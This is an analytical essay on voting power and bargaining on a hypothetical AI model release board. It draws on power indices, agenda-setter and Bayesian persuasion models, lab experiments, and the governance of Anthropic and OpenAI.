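A simple way to start looking for blocs is to keep a register with one row per seat. It records who appoints the member, who can remove them, who decides on reappointment, who pays them, who funds their employer and which other boards they sit on. Two seats that share an entry in any column may form a bloc.

The power to remove a member usually matters more than the power to appoint one. A member whom nobody can dismiss, and who doesn't want a second term, can vote against the appointer's wishes with few consequences. Financial dependence can work like a power of removal, because an evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer would find it hard to vote against that developer for long.

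The name in the register may belong to an intermediary. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for tracing control and distinguishes the ultimate controllers in an ownership chain from the intermediaries that pass control along. It notes that shareholders can have disproportionate influence through such chains without a majority stake. If a charity funds the public-interest member and an investor in the developer funds the charity, the register should include the investor. The review also covers measures of how central somebody is in a network. These can suggest where to look, but they measure connections rather than votes, and a well-connected director may still have an ordinary vote.

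Seats form a bloc only if somebody can make them vote the same way when their occupants disagree. Similar opinions aren't enough, so a regulator and an evaluator who both distrust a model are still two players. Documents seldom prove that anyone has this power, so it is best to calculate the scores twice, with the bloc and without it.

### Why a merger can lower the score

To encode a bloc, the analyst replaces its seats with one player that has all their votes, then lists the minimal winning coalitions again. Suppose the evaluator on the five-seat board always votes with the developer. The bloc has two votes, the other three members have one each, and three votes are needed to win. The bloc can win with any one of the others, and the three others can win together, so there are four minimal winning coalitions. The bloc is in three of them and each other member is in two, which makes nine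 memberships in total. The bloc therefore scores 3/9, or 1/3, although its two seats scored 2/5 together as separate players.

The next table shows the effect of this and other mergers, with Coleman's power to prevent in the last column.

| Votes needed | Blocs | Public Good | Banzhaf | Power to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | None (developer and evaluator added together) | 2/5 | 2/5 | 38% each |
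| Three | Developer and evaluator | 1/3 | 1/2 | 75% |
| Three | Developer and evaluator; regulator and allied government | 1/3 per bloc | 1/3 per bloc | 50% per bloc |
| Three | Developer, evaluator and public-interest member | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Four | None (developer and evaluator added together) | 2/5 | 2/5 | 67% each |
| Four | Developer and evaluator | 1/3 | 2/5 | 100% |

The two seats' combined Public Good index falls because the merger removes coalitions. Of the ten original coalitions of three, three contain both the developer and the evaluator, six contain just one of them, and one contains neither. After the merger, the three that contain both become pairs of the bloc and one ally, and the one that contains neither is unchanged. The six that contain just one disappear, because adding the other merged seat makes one of the two remaining partners unnecessary. The two seats' share falls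 from 12 of 30 memberships to 3 of 9, because their count drops by three-quarters while every other member's drops by two-thirds.

The bloc belongs to fewer minimal winning coalitions because it needs fewer allies to win. The Banzhaf index still counts the three coalitions in which the bloc has two allies but needs only one, because each would lose without the bloc. The bloc's Banzhaf share therefore rises to 1/2.

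Adding the public-interest member gives the bloc three votes and makes it a dictator. The index falls from 2/5 to 1/3 when the second seat joins the developer's, then rises to 1 when the third does. An auditor who tracked only the index would get no warning just before the developer took control, and might even be reassured by the fall.

If approval takes four votes, the merger also gives the bloc of two a veto. The bloc's Public Good index still falls, and its Banzhaf index stays at 2/5. Only the power to prevent, which reaches 100 per cent, reflects the veto.

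If the regulator and the allied government also form a bloc, the board has two blocs with two votes each and a public-interest member with one, and any two of the three can win. The public-interest member's score rises from 2/9 to 1/3, though it still has only one vote.

The same thing happens in a real parliament. *Essays on Bargaining and Voting Power* (Nohn 2010), a thesis whose chapters on blocs Nohn wrote with Holler and others, uses the Basque parliament elected in 2005, where 38 of 75 seats make a majority. Three parties that had governed together held 32 seats. They score about 43 per cent in total as separate parties and 33 per cent as a bloc. If the two nationalist parties EHAK and Aralar also unite, as Nohn assumes, the parliament has the same minimal winning coalitions as the five-seat board with one merged pair.

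If the score falls after a merger, an auditor should conclude little more than that the list of coalitions has changed. It is more useful to report how many allies the bloc needs to approve a model, how many opponents can stop it, and whether one more seat would make it a dictator. The auditor should also report the Banzhaf index and the power to prevent. Without these measures, a developer could make itself look weaker by disclosing that it controls the evaluator, because counting their seats as one bloc can lower the score.

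### Dividing a bloc's power among its members

Replacing a bloc with one player gives no score to the members inside it. Alonso-Meijide, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2010), in *Two variations of the Public Good Index*, extended the index to boards with standing alliances, which the literature calls "a priori unions". Both of their versions work in two steps, following an approach that Guillermo Owen introduced for the Shapley value in 1977. They calculate the ordinary index for the game between alliances, and then divide each alliance's score among its members:

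score of *i* = *h*(alliance of *i*) × (share of *i* within the alliance).

The versions differ only in the second factor. The Solidarity version gives every member of an alliance the same share, because a public good benefits them all. The Owen Extended version counts, for each member, the parts of the alliance that include it and would be just large enough to win with the alliance's partners. Members with higher counts get larger shares.

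Holler and Nohn later added four more versions. In three "threat" versions, a member's share depends on how much power it would have if it left its alliance. In the first, all alliances then break up; in the second, only the member's own does; in the third, the rest of its alliance stays together. The fourth, the Union version, drops the two-step method and gives each member its alliance's full count, divided by the sum of these counts over all members.

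On the five-seat board where the regulator has a veto and needs two other votes, the regulator and the allied government might form one alliance and the developer and the evaluator another, while the public-interest member stays alone. The government alliance can then win with either of the other two players, and they cannot win without it. This gives two minimal winning coalitions of two players each, so the government alliance scores 1/2 and the other two players score 1/4 each.

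| Version | Regulator | Allied government | Developer and evaluator, each | Public-interest member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliances | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Solidarity | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Owen Extended | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Threat (all three) | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Union | 2/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 |

The Owen Extended shares come from dividing the credit in each of the two coalitions separately. With the developer and the evaluator, the regulator already has three votes and doesn't need the allied government, so it gets all the credit. With only the public-interest member, it also needs the allied government, and the regulator and the allied government share the credit equally. The regulator's average share is therefore 3/4 of the alliance's 1/2, or 3/8. The threat versions give the regulator twice as much as the allied government because the regulator would have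 twice the score outside the alliance.

For a release board, the threat versions are probably the most useful, since an alliance between governments can end and members will think about what they could do without it. The Solidarity and Union versions can give a positive score to a member whose vote never matters if its alliance is powerful. Nohn accepts this as a consequence of sharing a public good, but an auditor looking for decisive members would find it misleading. If an alliance cannot break, the division inside it does not affect the vote, so the analyst can leave it out.

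Holler calls fixed alliances "rather crude" because they give some coalitions no chance of forming. He also notes that the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices can violate local monotonicity once alliances are included, so switching to either of them does not remove that problem. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) nevertheless adds alliances to another index and applies it to the IMF as of March 2025.

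### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes two kinds of control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are financially disinterested, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders gets a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Stokel-Walker reports four directors for the trust and three for the founders.

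A body that appoints directors cannot necessarily tell them how to vote. In an announcement about a new trustee, Anthropic describes the trust's job as selecting directors and advising the board and leadership, which suggests that its appointees are free to disagree with it. According to the S-1, the company must also balance stockholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. But the trust can also remove its directors. Its four appointees are best treated as independent for a vote next week, but treating them as a bloc becomes more realistic over a year or two, because the trust could replace anyone who resisted it.

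The board also had a vacancy in 2026. Kingston, in a forum comment, quotes Anthropic's April 14 announcement that trust-appointed directors had become a majority. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that his seat was still empty on October 7, leaving three trust-appointed directors and three others, with chief executive Dario Amodei breaking ties.

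The next table adds up the scores on each side, assuming that all directors attend and decide by simple majority.

| Board | Who votes together | Trust's directors: Public Good (Banzhaf) | Other three: Public Good (Banzhaf) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven directors | Nobody | 57% (57%) | 43% (43%) |
| | The trust's four | 100% (100%) | 0% (0%) |
| | The other three only | 67% (36%) | 33% (64%) |
| Six, chief executive breaks ties | Nobody | 48% (40%) | 52% (60%) |
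| | The trust's three only | 33% (50%) | 67% (50%) |
| | The other three | 0% (0%) | 100% (100%) |

With a full board, the trust can decide every vote if its four directors follow it. If those four vote independently and the other three directors vote together, the three need only one of the four to win. As with the merged pair on the five-seat board, the three then score lower on the Public Good Index than their combined score when voting separately, and much higher on the Banzhaf index. In this case the Banzhaf index is the better measure of their power.

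The empty seat mattered more than any choice of index. With it empty, the trust could no longer outvote the other three seats, which could win every vote if they stayed together. Assuming they would do so was a strong assumption before the public offering, because preferred shareholders elected one of the three. It is a weaker assumption now that the founders' share controls the election of all three.

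These scores don't apply directly to releases, which two executives normally decide. General stockholder votes are a separate voting game. When a simple majority is enough, the founders' company is a dictator, meaning its votes alone decide the outcome, although its seven members still have to agree on how to use them.

The trust's powers could also change. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a supermajority of stockholders as a check on the trustees and says the threshold rises over time. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders leave. If overruling the trust takes both groups and nobody else, each group scores 1/2 on the decision to overrule and the trust scores 0, even while it can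 still elect most of the board.

### OpenAI's shared directors

The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, under the memorandum with California's attorney general. If the directors follow its instructions, the foundation is a dictator over the company's board, and the vote to analyze is the foundation's own. If they are independent, each of the *n* directors scores 1/*n* under simple majority, and the foundation has no vote.

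The difference between appointing and instructing matters less at OpenAI, because many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, as Stokel-Walker reports. They know the foundation's wishes without being told. If these directors are a majority of each board, they can control both whenever they agree. An auditor should therefore compare the two boards' member lists before choosing an assumption.

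Shared directors need a different encoding from blocs. A bloc is several seats treated as one player, while a shared director is one person who votes on two boards. Listing that person twice would suggest that the boards check each other, even though the same people vote on both.

Suppose a decision needs three votes on each of two five-member boards. If nobody sits on both, there are ten players with equal power. If four people sit on both boards and each board has one further member, there are six players. Any three shared directors can approve a decision alone, and any two can do so with the two members who sit on only one board. The Public Good index gives all six people 1/6. The Banzhaf index gives each shared director 1/5 and each of the other two members 1/10. A shared director has a 37.5 per cent chance of being critical, twice the 18.75 per cent chance each member has when the boards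 do not overlap.

OpenAI has kept Kolter, the safety committee's chair, on the foundation's board only, and Christiano attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. Both score zero on the Public Good Index for the company's board, which here is a sign of separation from the business. An analyst has to look for their formal power in the foundation and in the committee's authority to halt releases.

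## Bargaining that the voting game leaves out

Even a perfect list of seats, blocs and winning coalitions describes only the last step of a decision, when members vote yes or no on a fixed proposal. It leaves out who wrote the proposal, what each member would lose by refusing, which conditions members can attach, what they can trade across decisions and what threats anyone can make. Any of these can change the outcome without changing the winning coalitions, and therefore without changing the Public Good Index.

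### The same votes under two procedures

Suppose the five-seat board has to decide how strong a model's safeguards must be, on a scale from 0 to 10. The current rule is 9, and a change needs three votes. The developer's ideal is 1, the allied government's is 4, the regulator's is 5, the evaluator's is 6 and the public-interest member's is 8. Each member prefers the option closer to its ideal.

If any member can propose amendments, the board settles on 5. The developer, the allied government and the regulator prefer 5 to anything stricter, and the regulator, the evaluator and the public-interest member prefer it to anything weaker.

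Now suppose that only the developer can make a proposal, that it gets only one, and that the rule stays at 9 if the proposal fails. The regulator's ideal is 5, so it will accept anything down to 1, which is as far from 5 as 9 is. The allied government would accept even 0. The developer can therefore propose its own ideal of 1 and win three votes to two. The regulator is indifferent between 1 and 9, so if it would vote no, the developer can offer 1.1 instead.

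Every member's Public Good index is 1/5 under both procedures. In this example, any member with the sole right to propose would get its ideal outcome. The public-interest member, for instance, could get 8, because all five members prefer 8 to 9.

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out this mechanism for local referendums on public spending. An official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget, and the voters can only accept it or fall back on an amount fixed by law. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the official wants the largest budget that will pass. If the fallback is less than the median voter wants, lowering it further can only help the official, because voters will approve a very large budget to avoid having almost no school.

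On the five-seat board, the developer could lower the rule only to 3 if the current rule were 7, and could not lower it if the rule were already 5. Founders who set a very strict default to restrain the developer may end up helping it, since a majority will accept a much weaker rule to escape one it finds far too strict. But if the default were weak, such as 2, the developer could keep it by proposing nothing.

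The charter gives the developer this kind of control, because members answer yes or no to the application as filed. Refusal means no release, so the developer has more leverage when the members whose votes it needs want the model more. A regulator that can easily do without the model can hold out for strong safeguards, but an allied government that wants it for its own defence may not be able to.

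Requiring more votes weakens the developer's control. If changing the rule from 9 took four votes, the developer would also have to satisfy the evaluator, and the lowest rule it could pass would be 3. If the change took all five votes, the lowest would be 7. Every member would still score 1/5 on the index. But unanimity would also let the developer stop the board from tightening a weak rule, even if every member could propose a change.

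### More than one proposal

Romer and Rosenthal consider a single vote, but the charter does not stop a developer from applying again after a refusal. If members expect a better offer next month, they have a reason to turn down the first one, especially if the delay hurts the developer more than it hurts them.

Repeated proposals can also help the proposer if each approved proposal becomes the new default. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies this case with a proposer who adapts each proposal to the result of the last vote but cannot make binding promises about later ones, and with voters who look ahead. If preferences meet a condition that usually holds when there are many ways to combine or divide things, the proposer gets its favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the first default.

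Looking ahead may not protect the members. Suppose the board has 100 early-access places, 20 for each member, and the developer can propose a new division twice. If the first proposal fails, the developer will use the second to raise its own share to 60, leaving two members with their 20 places each and the other two with none. Suppose everyone knows that the evaluator and the public-interest member would get none. They then lose nothing by voting for a first proposal that gives the developer all 100 places, and if they vote yes when indifferent, it passes.

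The safeguards scale does not meet the condition, because once the rule is 5, no majority will vote to change it, however many proposals the developer makes. But a real application combines safeguards with access, timing, price and reporting, which gives a developer many more ways to find a majority for a change it wants.

### Conditions and trades

Under the charter, a member can get a condition into an application only by persuading the developer to write it in. The developer needs two other votes and can seek the two that require the fewest concessions. In the safeguards example, those votes belong to the allied government and the regulator, so the developer can ignore what the evaluator and the public-interest member ask for.

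Even if the board could write conditions itself, the developer could refuse to release the model under them. Suppose the board would choose safeguards at level 5, but the developer will release only at level 4 or below. Members who prefer a release at 4 to no release will settle for 4. The developer gains if it can convince them that its limit is 3, which is easier if they depend on it for information about its costs.

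Members can also trade votes across decisions. Suppose the developer has filed two applications and votes for both. The allied government strongly supports the first, and the regulator supports the second just as strongly. Each mildly opposes the other's application, while the evaluator and the public-interest member oppose both. Without a trade, each application fails by two votes to three. If the regulator and the allied government agree to support each other's application, both pass by three to two. The two are better off, and the developer gets two approvals it could not have won separately. An analyst who treats each vote as a separate game would assign every member a Public Good Index of 1/5 in both games and miss the trade.

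Private benefits make such deals easier. Agranov's survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020) describes an experiment by Christiansen and colleagues in which three people with different ideal policies chose one policy, sometimes with money to share as well. Theory predicts that the group will choose the middle member's ideal when there is no money, but shift towards one of the extremes when there is, because the two extreme members can sometimes pay each other to leave the middle member out. The groups' policies did shift when money was available, and first proposals passed much more often. Total welfare was also generally higher, so founders who ban side payments may give up some useful compromises, although the people who bear the risks of a release board's deals may have no seat on it.

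### Dividing a prize

David Baron and John Ferejohn's 1989 model is the standard way to study bargaining over a fixed prize. A committee with one unit to divide picks a member at random to propose a division, which the others accept or reject. If the proposal fails, the prize shrinks to a fraction *δ* of its size and the committee picks a proposer again.

Many outcomes are possible if members can base their behaviour on everything that has happened so far, so scholars usually assume that they ignore the past. With *n* members and *q* votes needed, the proposer then buys the *q* − 1 votes it lacks at the lowest price each partner will accept:

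partner's share = *δ*/*n*, proposer's share = 1 − (*q* − 1) × *δ*/*n*.

On the five-seat board with no cost of delay (*δ* = 1), waiting for another round is worth 1/5 to each member. The proposer therefore gives two partners 1/5 each, keeps 3/5 and leaves the other two with nothing. Before anyone knows who will propose, each member expects (1/5 × 3/5) + (4/5 × 1/2 × 1/5) = 1/5, the same as its Public Good index.

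The match depends on everyone having an equal chance to propose. Suppose the developer always proposes, and let *v* be each other member's expected payoff. Each has an even chance of being one of the two partners, who receive *δv*, so *v* = *δv*/2, which holds only if *v* = 0. The developer therefore takes the whole prize, even though its vote has the same weight as everyone else's.

A veto can have nearly as large an effect. Winter (1994), in *Voting And Vetoing*, shows that members without a veto earn nothing in equilibrium, and studies deadlines and additional non-veto members as ways to limit the veto member's power. Sung (2007), in *Experimental Economic Approaches on Trade Negotiations*, gives equations for a committee of three in which one member has a veto, two votes are enough and proposers are random. Solving them gives each member without a veto

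2(1 − *δ*) / (6 − 5*δ*).

The bargaining model gives each of these members about 29 per cent if a refusal halves the prize, 8 per cent if it shrinks the prize by 5 per cent, and nothing if delay does not shrink the prize. The Public Good index gives each of them 25 per cent in every case, which matches the bargaining model only if a refusal destroys a third of the prize.

Veto members may gain even more when each decision stays in force until the next one. Nunnari (2020), in *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power*, finds that the veto member eventually gets almost everything, no matter how the committee first divided the prize. *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining* finds a less extreme result with three players, where the two without a veto can protect each other if they are patient and start with large shares, because each knows it could be the next to lose out.

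### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments with student volunteers partly support these models. In Sung's experiment, groups of three divided $30. Everyone entered a proposal, a computer picked one at random, and the group voted on it. Two veto treatments each had 33 inexperienced subjects, and the player with the veto kept it throughout the session.

When a refusal cost 5 per cent of the money, groups with a veto player took an average of 1.95 rounds of voting to agree, compared with 1.38 for groups without one. When a refusal cost half the money, the averages were 1.16 and 1.15. The veto therefore slowed decisions mainly when delay cost little. A veto would probably also slow decisions on a release board that loses little by postponing them.

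When delay costs were low, the players without a veto did much better than the theory predicts. They received about 23 per cent each, compared with a prediction of 8 per cent from Sung's equations and 4 per cent in the paper's own table. When delay costs were high, they received 26 per cent, which is more than the table's 20 per cent but slightly less than the equations' 29 per cent, so it is unclear whether they did better than predicted there too.

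In *Veto power in committees*, Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010) report that a veto substantially strengthened a proposer's position and that players without one were much more willing to compromise. Agranov adds that most of the extra delay arose because players without a veto could not pass their own proposals immediately. In a further treatment that separated the veto from the right to propose, the veto mattered more.

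Sung also studied groups in which two players had five votes each and the third had one. Any two players could win together, so each had a Public Good index of 1/3. Inexperienced players with one vote received 32.5 per cent of the money on average, which was close to their index value and far more than their share of the votes.

Montero, Sefton and Zhang (2005), in *Enlargement and the Balance of Power*, ran a less structured negotiation with 160 students in Nottingham. Groups divided 120 points, and anyone could post a proposal on screen, replace it or support someone else's until one had enough votes. In the first of three games, players had 3, 2 and 2 votes and needed 5, so the player with 3 votes had a veto. In the second, the same players needed 4, so any two could win. The third added a player with 1 vote and again required 5.

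The next table compares their average earnings in the last four of ten rounds with what each index would give them. The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik predictions come from Montero and colleagues, and the Public Good figures follow from the minimal winning coalitions.

| Game | Player | Public Good | Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest has a veto | Three votes | 60 | 72 | 80 | 91.1 |
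| | Each with two votes | 30 | 24 | 20 | 14.4 |
| Any two can win | Three votes | 40 | 40 | 40 | 47.2 |
| | Each with two votes | 40 | 40 | 40 | 36.4 |
| New member, no veto | Three votes | 34.3 | 50 | 50 | 68.9 |
| | Each with two votes | 34.3 | 30 | 30 | 25.1 |
| | One vote | 17.1 | 10 | 10 | 0.9 |

None of the indices predicts the earnings well in the first and third games, and the Public Good index is the furthest off. Between the second game and the third, the largest player's Public Good index falls from 1/3 to 2/7, even though that player's earnings rose by almost half. The other two indices correctly predict a rise.

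The experiment provides useful evidence about the Public Good index's focus on minimal coalitions, but it is not a decisive test, because Holler never meant the index to measure shares of a prize. Across the three games, minimal coalitions formed in 46 per cent of groups in the first round and 85 per cent in the last, as players learned that they could leave people out. But some of these coalitions were much more common than others. The third game has three minimal winning coalitions, and the one that excludes the largest player formed in only 8 of 160 negotiations.

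Every extra partner cost the students points, which is not true when a board votes on whether a model is safe.

Procedure also affects bargaining in the laboratory. Agranov describes an experiment by Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer with committees of five, the same size as the release board. When members could only accept or reject a proposal, the first one usually passed. When a randomly chosen member could amend it before the vote, decisions took longer, proposers got a smaller share, and coalitions were often larger than necessary. Founders who want the developer to have less control could allow amendments, but decisions would probably be slower.

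Private conversations may instead help the proposer. When Agranov and Tergiman let members of five-person majority committees send messages before the proposal, the other members competed for a place in the coalition by telling the proposer how little they would accept, and proposers' shares rose. In committees that needed unanimity, members mostly sent public messages about fairness, and the results became more equal. A developer that lobbies board members one at a time could benefit from the same competition. An open meeting before the developer files would make this harder.

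In *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, Baranski and Morton (2021) pooled the data from all majority-rule experiments on the Baron–Ferejohn model up to 2018. Proposers demanded more than others and most groups agreed without delay, as the theory predicts. But when a proposal failed, players retaliated against the proposer and those who had supported it. Fear of retaliation may help explain why proposers usually take less than the model allows. Members of a permanent board will bargain with each other many times, so they have even more reason to limit their demands.

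### The dispute over the European Union

In the 1990s, the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis argued that scholars should stop applying power indices to the European Union. Their main objections were that the indices treat all coalitions as equally plausible, although governments with similar views are more likely to vote together, and that they leave out the procedure for making laws. The European Commission drafts most proposals, and the governments in the Council generally need unanimity to amend one but only a qualified majority to accept it. The Commission can therefore choose the proposal it likes best among those that would pass.

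Both objections apply to the safeguards example. If only members next to each other on the scale form coalitions, three of the board's ten minimal winning coalitions remain: the developer, allied government and regulator; the allied government, regulator and evaluator; and the regulator, evaluator and public-interest member. Counting only these, the Public Good Index is 1/3 for the regulator, 2/9 each for the allied government and the evaluator, and 1/9 each for the developer and the public-interest member.

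This improves the measurement if amendments are open, because the regulator does get its way. But if only the developer can propose, the member who gets its ideal outcome now has the joint lowest score. Accounting for preferences but ignoring the procedure can therefore make the measurement worse.

Defenders of the indices reply that a constitution's designers should judge it without knowing members' preferences. Preferences change, and a rule that looks fair only because of what today's members want may be unfair to their successors. The reply is convincing for a release board, whose members may hold quite different views of the risks after one more generation of models.

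It answers only the first objection, though. The right to propose is part of the rules, and founders can know who has it without knowing members' views. Napel includes agenda rights, voting weights and vetoes among the institutional arrangements that can make power unequal. An analyst can accept the case for a priori measurement and still take agenda rights into account.

Napel and Mika Widgrén proposed a measure in 2004 that can include them. They ask how much the outcome would change if a member's preferences changed slightly. If *x*\* is the outcome and *λᵢ* is member *i*'s ideal, the member's power for a given set of preferences is

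∂*x*\*/∂*λᵢ*.

If amendments are open, moving the regulator's ideal from 5 to 5.1 moves the outcome by the same amount, so the regulator's power is 1. A small change in any other member's ideal has no effect, so their power is 0.

An a priori measure averages over the preferences members might have. Suppose each member's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, independently of the others. With open amendments, each member is in the middle a fifth of the time, so everyone's average power is 0.2. This equals the Shapley–Shubik index, which Napel interprets as the chance of being the member in the middle.

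If only the developer can propose, and only once, with a current rule of 10, it gets its own ideal unless too few colleagues prefer that to the current rule. The outcome is the larger of the developer's ideal and 2*L* − 10, where *L* is the second-lowest ideal among the other four members. The developer's ideal is larger 91.25 per cent of the time, so its average power is about 0.91. In the remaining cases, the outcome moves two points for every point that *L* moves. This power is split among the other four members, who average about 0.04 each.

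The measure therefore reflects the right to propose without using anyone's actual preferences. It can still mislead in a single case, so the average over many possible preferences is safer. If the current rule were 8 in the original example, the developer could bring it down to 2, close to its ideal of 1. A slight change in the developer's ideal would not change that outcome, so its measured power would be 0, while the regulator's would be 2.

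Modelling the bargaining requires the analyst to assume much more. According to *The Setter Model* (Rosenthal, 2012), a prediction requires specifying the preferences of the agenda setters and the voters, the rules, whether voters look ahead, and what everyone knows. Few new boards could supply all of this. A practical compromise is to calculate the ordinary index and state next to it who can propose, who can amend, and what happens after a refusal. If only one member can propose, the analyst should also work through an example like the one above with several defaults.

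### A valid vote that lasted four days

People without votes can also bargain after a decision, as OpenAI's employees and investors did when the board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it, as Stokel-Walker recounts. The board had six directors, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The other four were exactly enough for a majority, so they formed a minimal winning coalition.

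The list of winning coalitions correctly identified who could dismiss the chief executive, but it didn't cover what would happen next. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. One of the four directors, Ilya Sutskever, said he regretted his part in the dismissal and signed the employees' letter.

The employees could not overturn the vote, but they could change its consequences. The directors had voted to keep the same company under a different chief executive. By the following week, the realistic alternative to bringing Altman back was a company without most of its staff. Like Romer and Rosenthal's voters, the directors faced a fallback so bad that they accepted an outcome they had just voted against.

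A developer could put a release board in a similar position after a refusal, for example by threatening to move its work to another country. The regulator and the allied government might be able to enforce the refusal by law, which OpenAI's directors could not do. Before the board first has to refuse a model, it is worth settling whether they would enforce the decision.

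## When one member controls the evidence

A board that is ready to enforce a refusal also needs evidence to decide when to refuse. On the five-seat board, members get most of their information about a model from the developer. The developer runs most of the tests, decides which results go into the application, and has usually worked with the model for months before anyone else sees it. The other members can outvote the developer, but they rely on its account of the model when they vote.

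### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Power indices measure only formal authority, because they are calculated from a list of the groups that have the right to decide.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal, such as a board of directors, has the right to choose a project. An agent, such as the company's management, investigates the options and recommends one. The principal learns what each option is worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. An informed principal chooses its own favourite. If only the agent is informed, the principal accepts the recommendation for fear of picking something worse. The agent therefore has real authority with probability

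(1 − *E*) × *e*.

If the developer can always judge a model for itself, and the other members of the five-seat board can do so one time in five, the developer has real authority over 80 per cent of decisions, although its Public Good index is still 1/5.

Overload, urgency and having more than one superior all increase an agent's real authority. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors who get involved only once the documents arrive usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. Members of a release board who first hear of a model when the developer files its application would be in much the same position. Having several superiors matters because a member who investigates does all the work but shares the benefit with colleagues, so each has a reason to leave the work to somebody else. Adding two independent members to the five-seat board would cut the developer's index from 1/5 to 1/7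 under majority rule, but could also make every other member less diligent.

Leaving an agent with real authority has advantages too. An agent that expects its superior to overrule it has less reason to investigate and may share less of what it finds. A developer that expects the board to use every bad result against it may run fewer tests.

One assumption in Aghion and Tirole's model suits a release board poorly. They generally assume that the agent's favourite project does the principal some good, so accepting it blindly is better than doing nothing. But releasing a dangerous AI model can be far worse than releasing none, so an uninformed board may sensibly refuse everything. The developer then has to provide evidence to win approval, and its power depends on what kind of evidence it can choose.

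### Designing a test that most models pass

Suppose 60 of every 100 models that come before the board are safe, and nobody can tell which without a test. Members approve a model only if they think it is at least 80 per cent likely to be safe, so without a test they refuse all 100. If a test shows exactly which models are safe, they approve those 60.

Now suppose the developer is allowed to design the test and wants as many approvals as possible. It chooses one that passes all 60 safe models and 15 of the 40 unsafe ones (37.5 per cent). Exactly 80 per cent of the 75 models that pass are safe, so members approve all 75, including the 15 unsafe ones.

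The developer hasn't lied. Members know how the test works and see every result, and a pass is just convincing enough. In general, if the prior chance of safety is *p* and members require a higher chance *t*, the developer's best test passes every safe model and this share of the unsafe ones:

*p*(1 − *t*) / [*t*(1 − *p*)].

The board then approves a share *p*/*t* of all models.

Members are no better off with this test than if they had refused every release. A threshold of 80 per cent implies that they consider an unsafe release four times as bad as a safe release is good, so the harm from the 15 unsafe releases exactly cancels the benefit of the 60 safe ones.

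Changing the test does not change the winning coalitions, so all the voting scores stay the same. If a conflict-of-interest rule removes the developer's vote, its score falls to 0, but it still gets 75 approvals, provided the other members all approve at 80 per cent. An analyst could reasonably treat the developer as a veto member, because the board approves nothing without a test and only the developer can supply one. That would raise its score to 1/3, whether the test is lenient or fully revealing.

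Examples of this kind come from the literature on persuasion. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow set out the basic approach in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), using a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate to convince a judge.

### Persuading a group

A board is harder to persuade than a single judge if its members need different amounts of evidence, but a board can also be easier to persuade. Ricardo Alonso and Odilon Câmara studied both possibilities in *Persuading Voters* (2016).

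Suppose the developer always votes yes, while the allied government needs to be 65 per cent confident that a model is safe, the regulator 75 per cent, the evaluator 80 per cent and the public-interest member 90 per cent. The developer designs its test to satisfy the most demanding member whose vote it needs.

| Votes needed | Most demanding member needed | Models approved, out of 100 | Unsafe models approved |
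|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Regulator (75%) | 80 | 20 |
| Four | Evaluator (80%) | 75 | 15 |
| Five | Public-interest member (90%) | 67 | 7 |

Every member's Public Good index is 1/5 in all three rows, but a higher threshold forces the developer to use a more informative test. Alonso and Câmara give conditions under which most voters prefer a supermajority rule for this reason.

They also show that someone who controls the evidence can use different results to persuade different winning coalitions. Suppose that, of 100 models, 20 are safe, 40 are dangerous only because of their hacking skills, and 40 only because they could help someone make a biological weapon. The regulator and the allied government worry only about hacking, and the evaluator and the public-interest member only about biology. Each accepts at most a 20 per cent chance of the danger it worries about. Without a test, each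 sees a 40 per cent chance and votes no.

The developer then designs a test with two possible results, "no hacking danger" and "no biological danger". Each dangerous model gets the result that is true of it, and half of the safe models get each result. Either result satisfies two members, and the developer's own vote completes the majority. The board approves all 100 models, 80 of them dangerous, even though every result was true and every member voted sensibly. If a dangerous release is again four times as bad as a harmless one is good, the other four members would all have been better off with no test.

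Requiring four votes would prevent most of this. At least one member from each pair would have to agree, so at least 60 per cent of the approved models would have to be safe. Because only 20 models are safe, the board could approve at most 33.

Bernard Caillaud and Jean Tirole, in *Consensus Building* (2007), consider a sponsor who can also choose whom to inform. The sponsor may need to convince only one key member, whose support then brings others along. They call this a persuasion cascade. If the regulator and the public-interest member trust the evaluator's judgement, a developer that convinces the evaluator gets three votes in addition to its own. The other two would stop following the evaluator if they had good evidence of their own, so the three are not a bloc. Caillaud and Tirole also find that a sponsor benefits when the group's members have similar interests, so founders who choose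 like-minded members to avoid deadlock may make the board easier for the developer to persuade.

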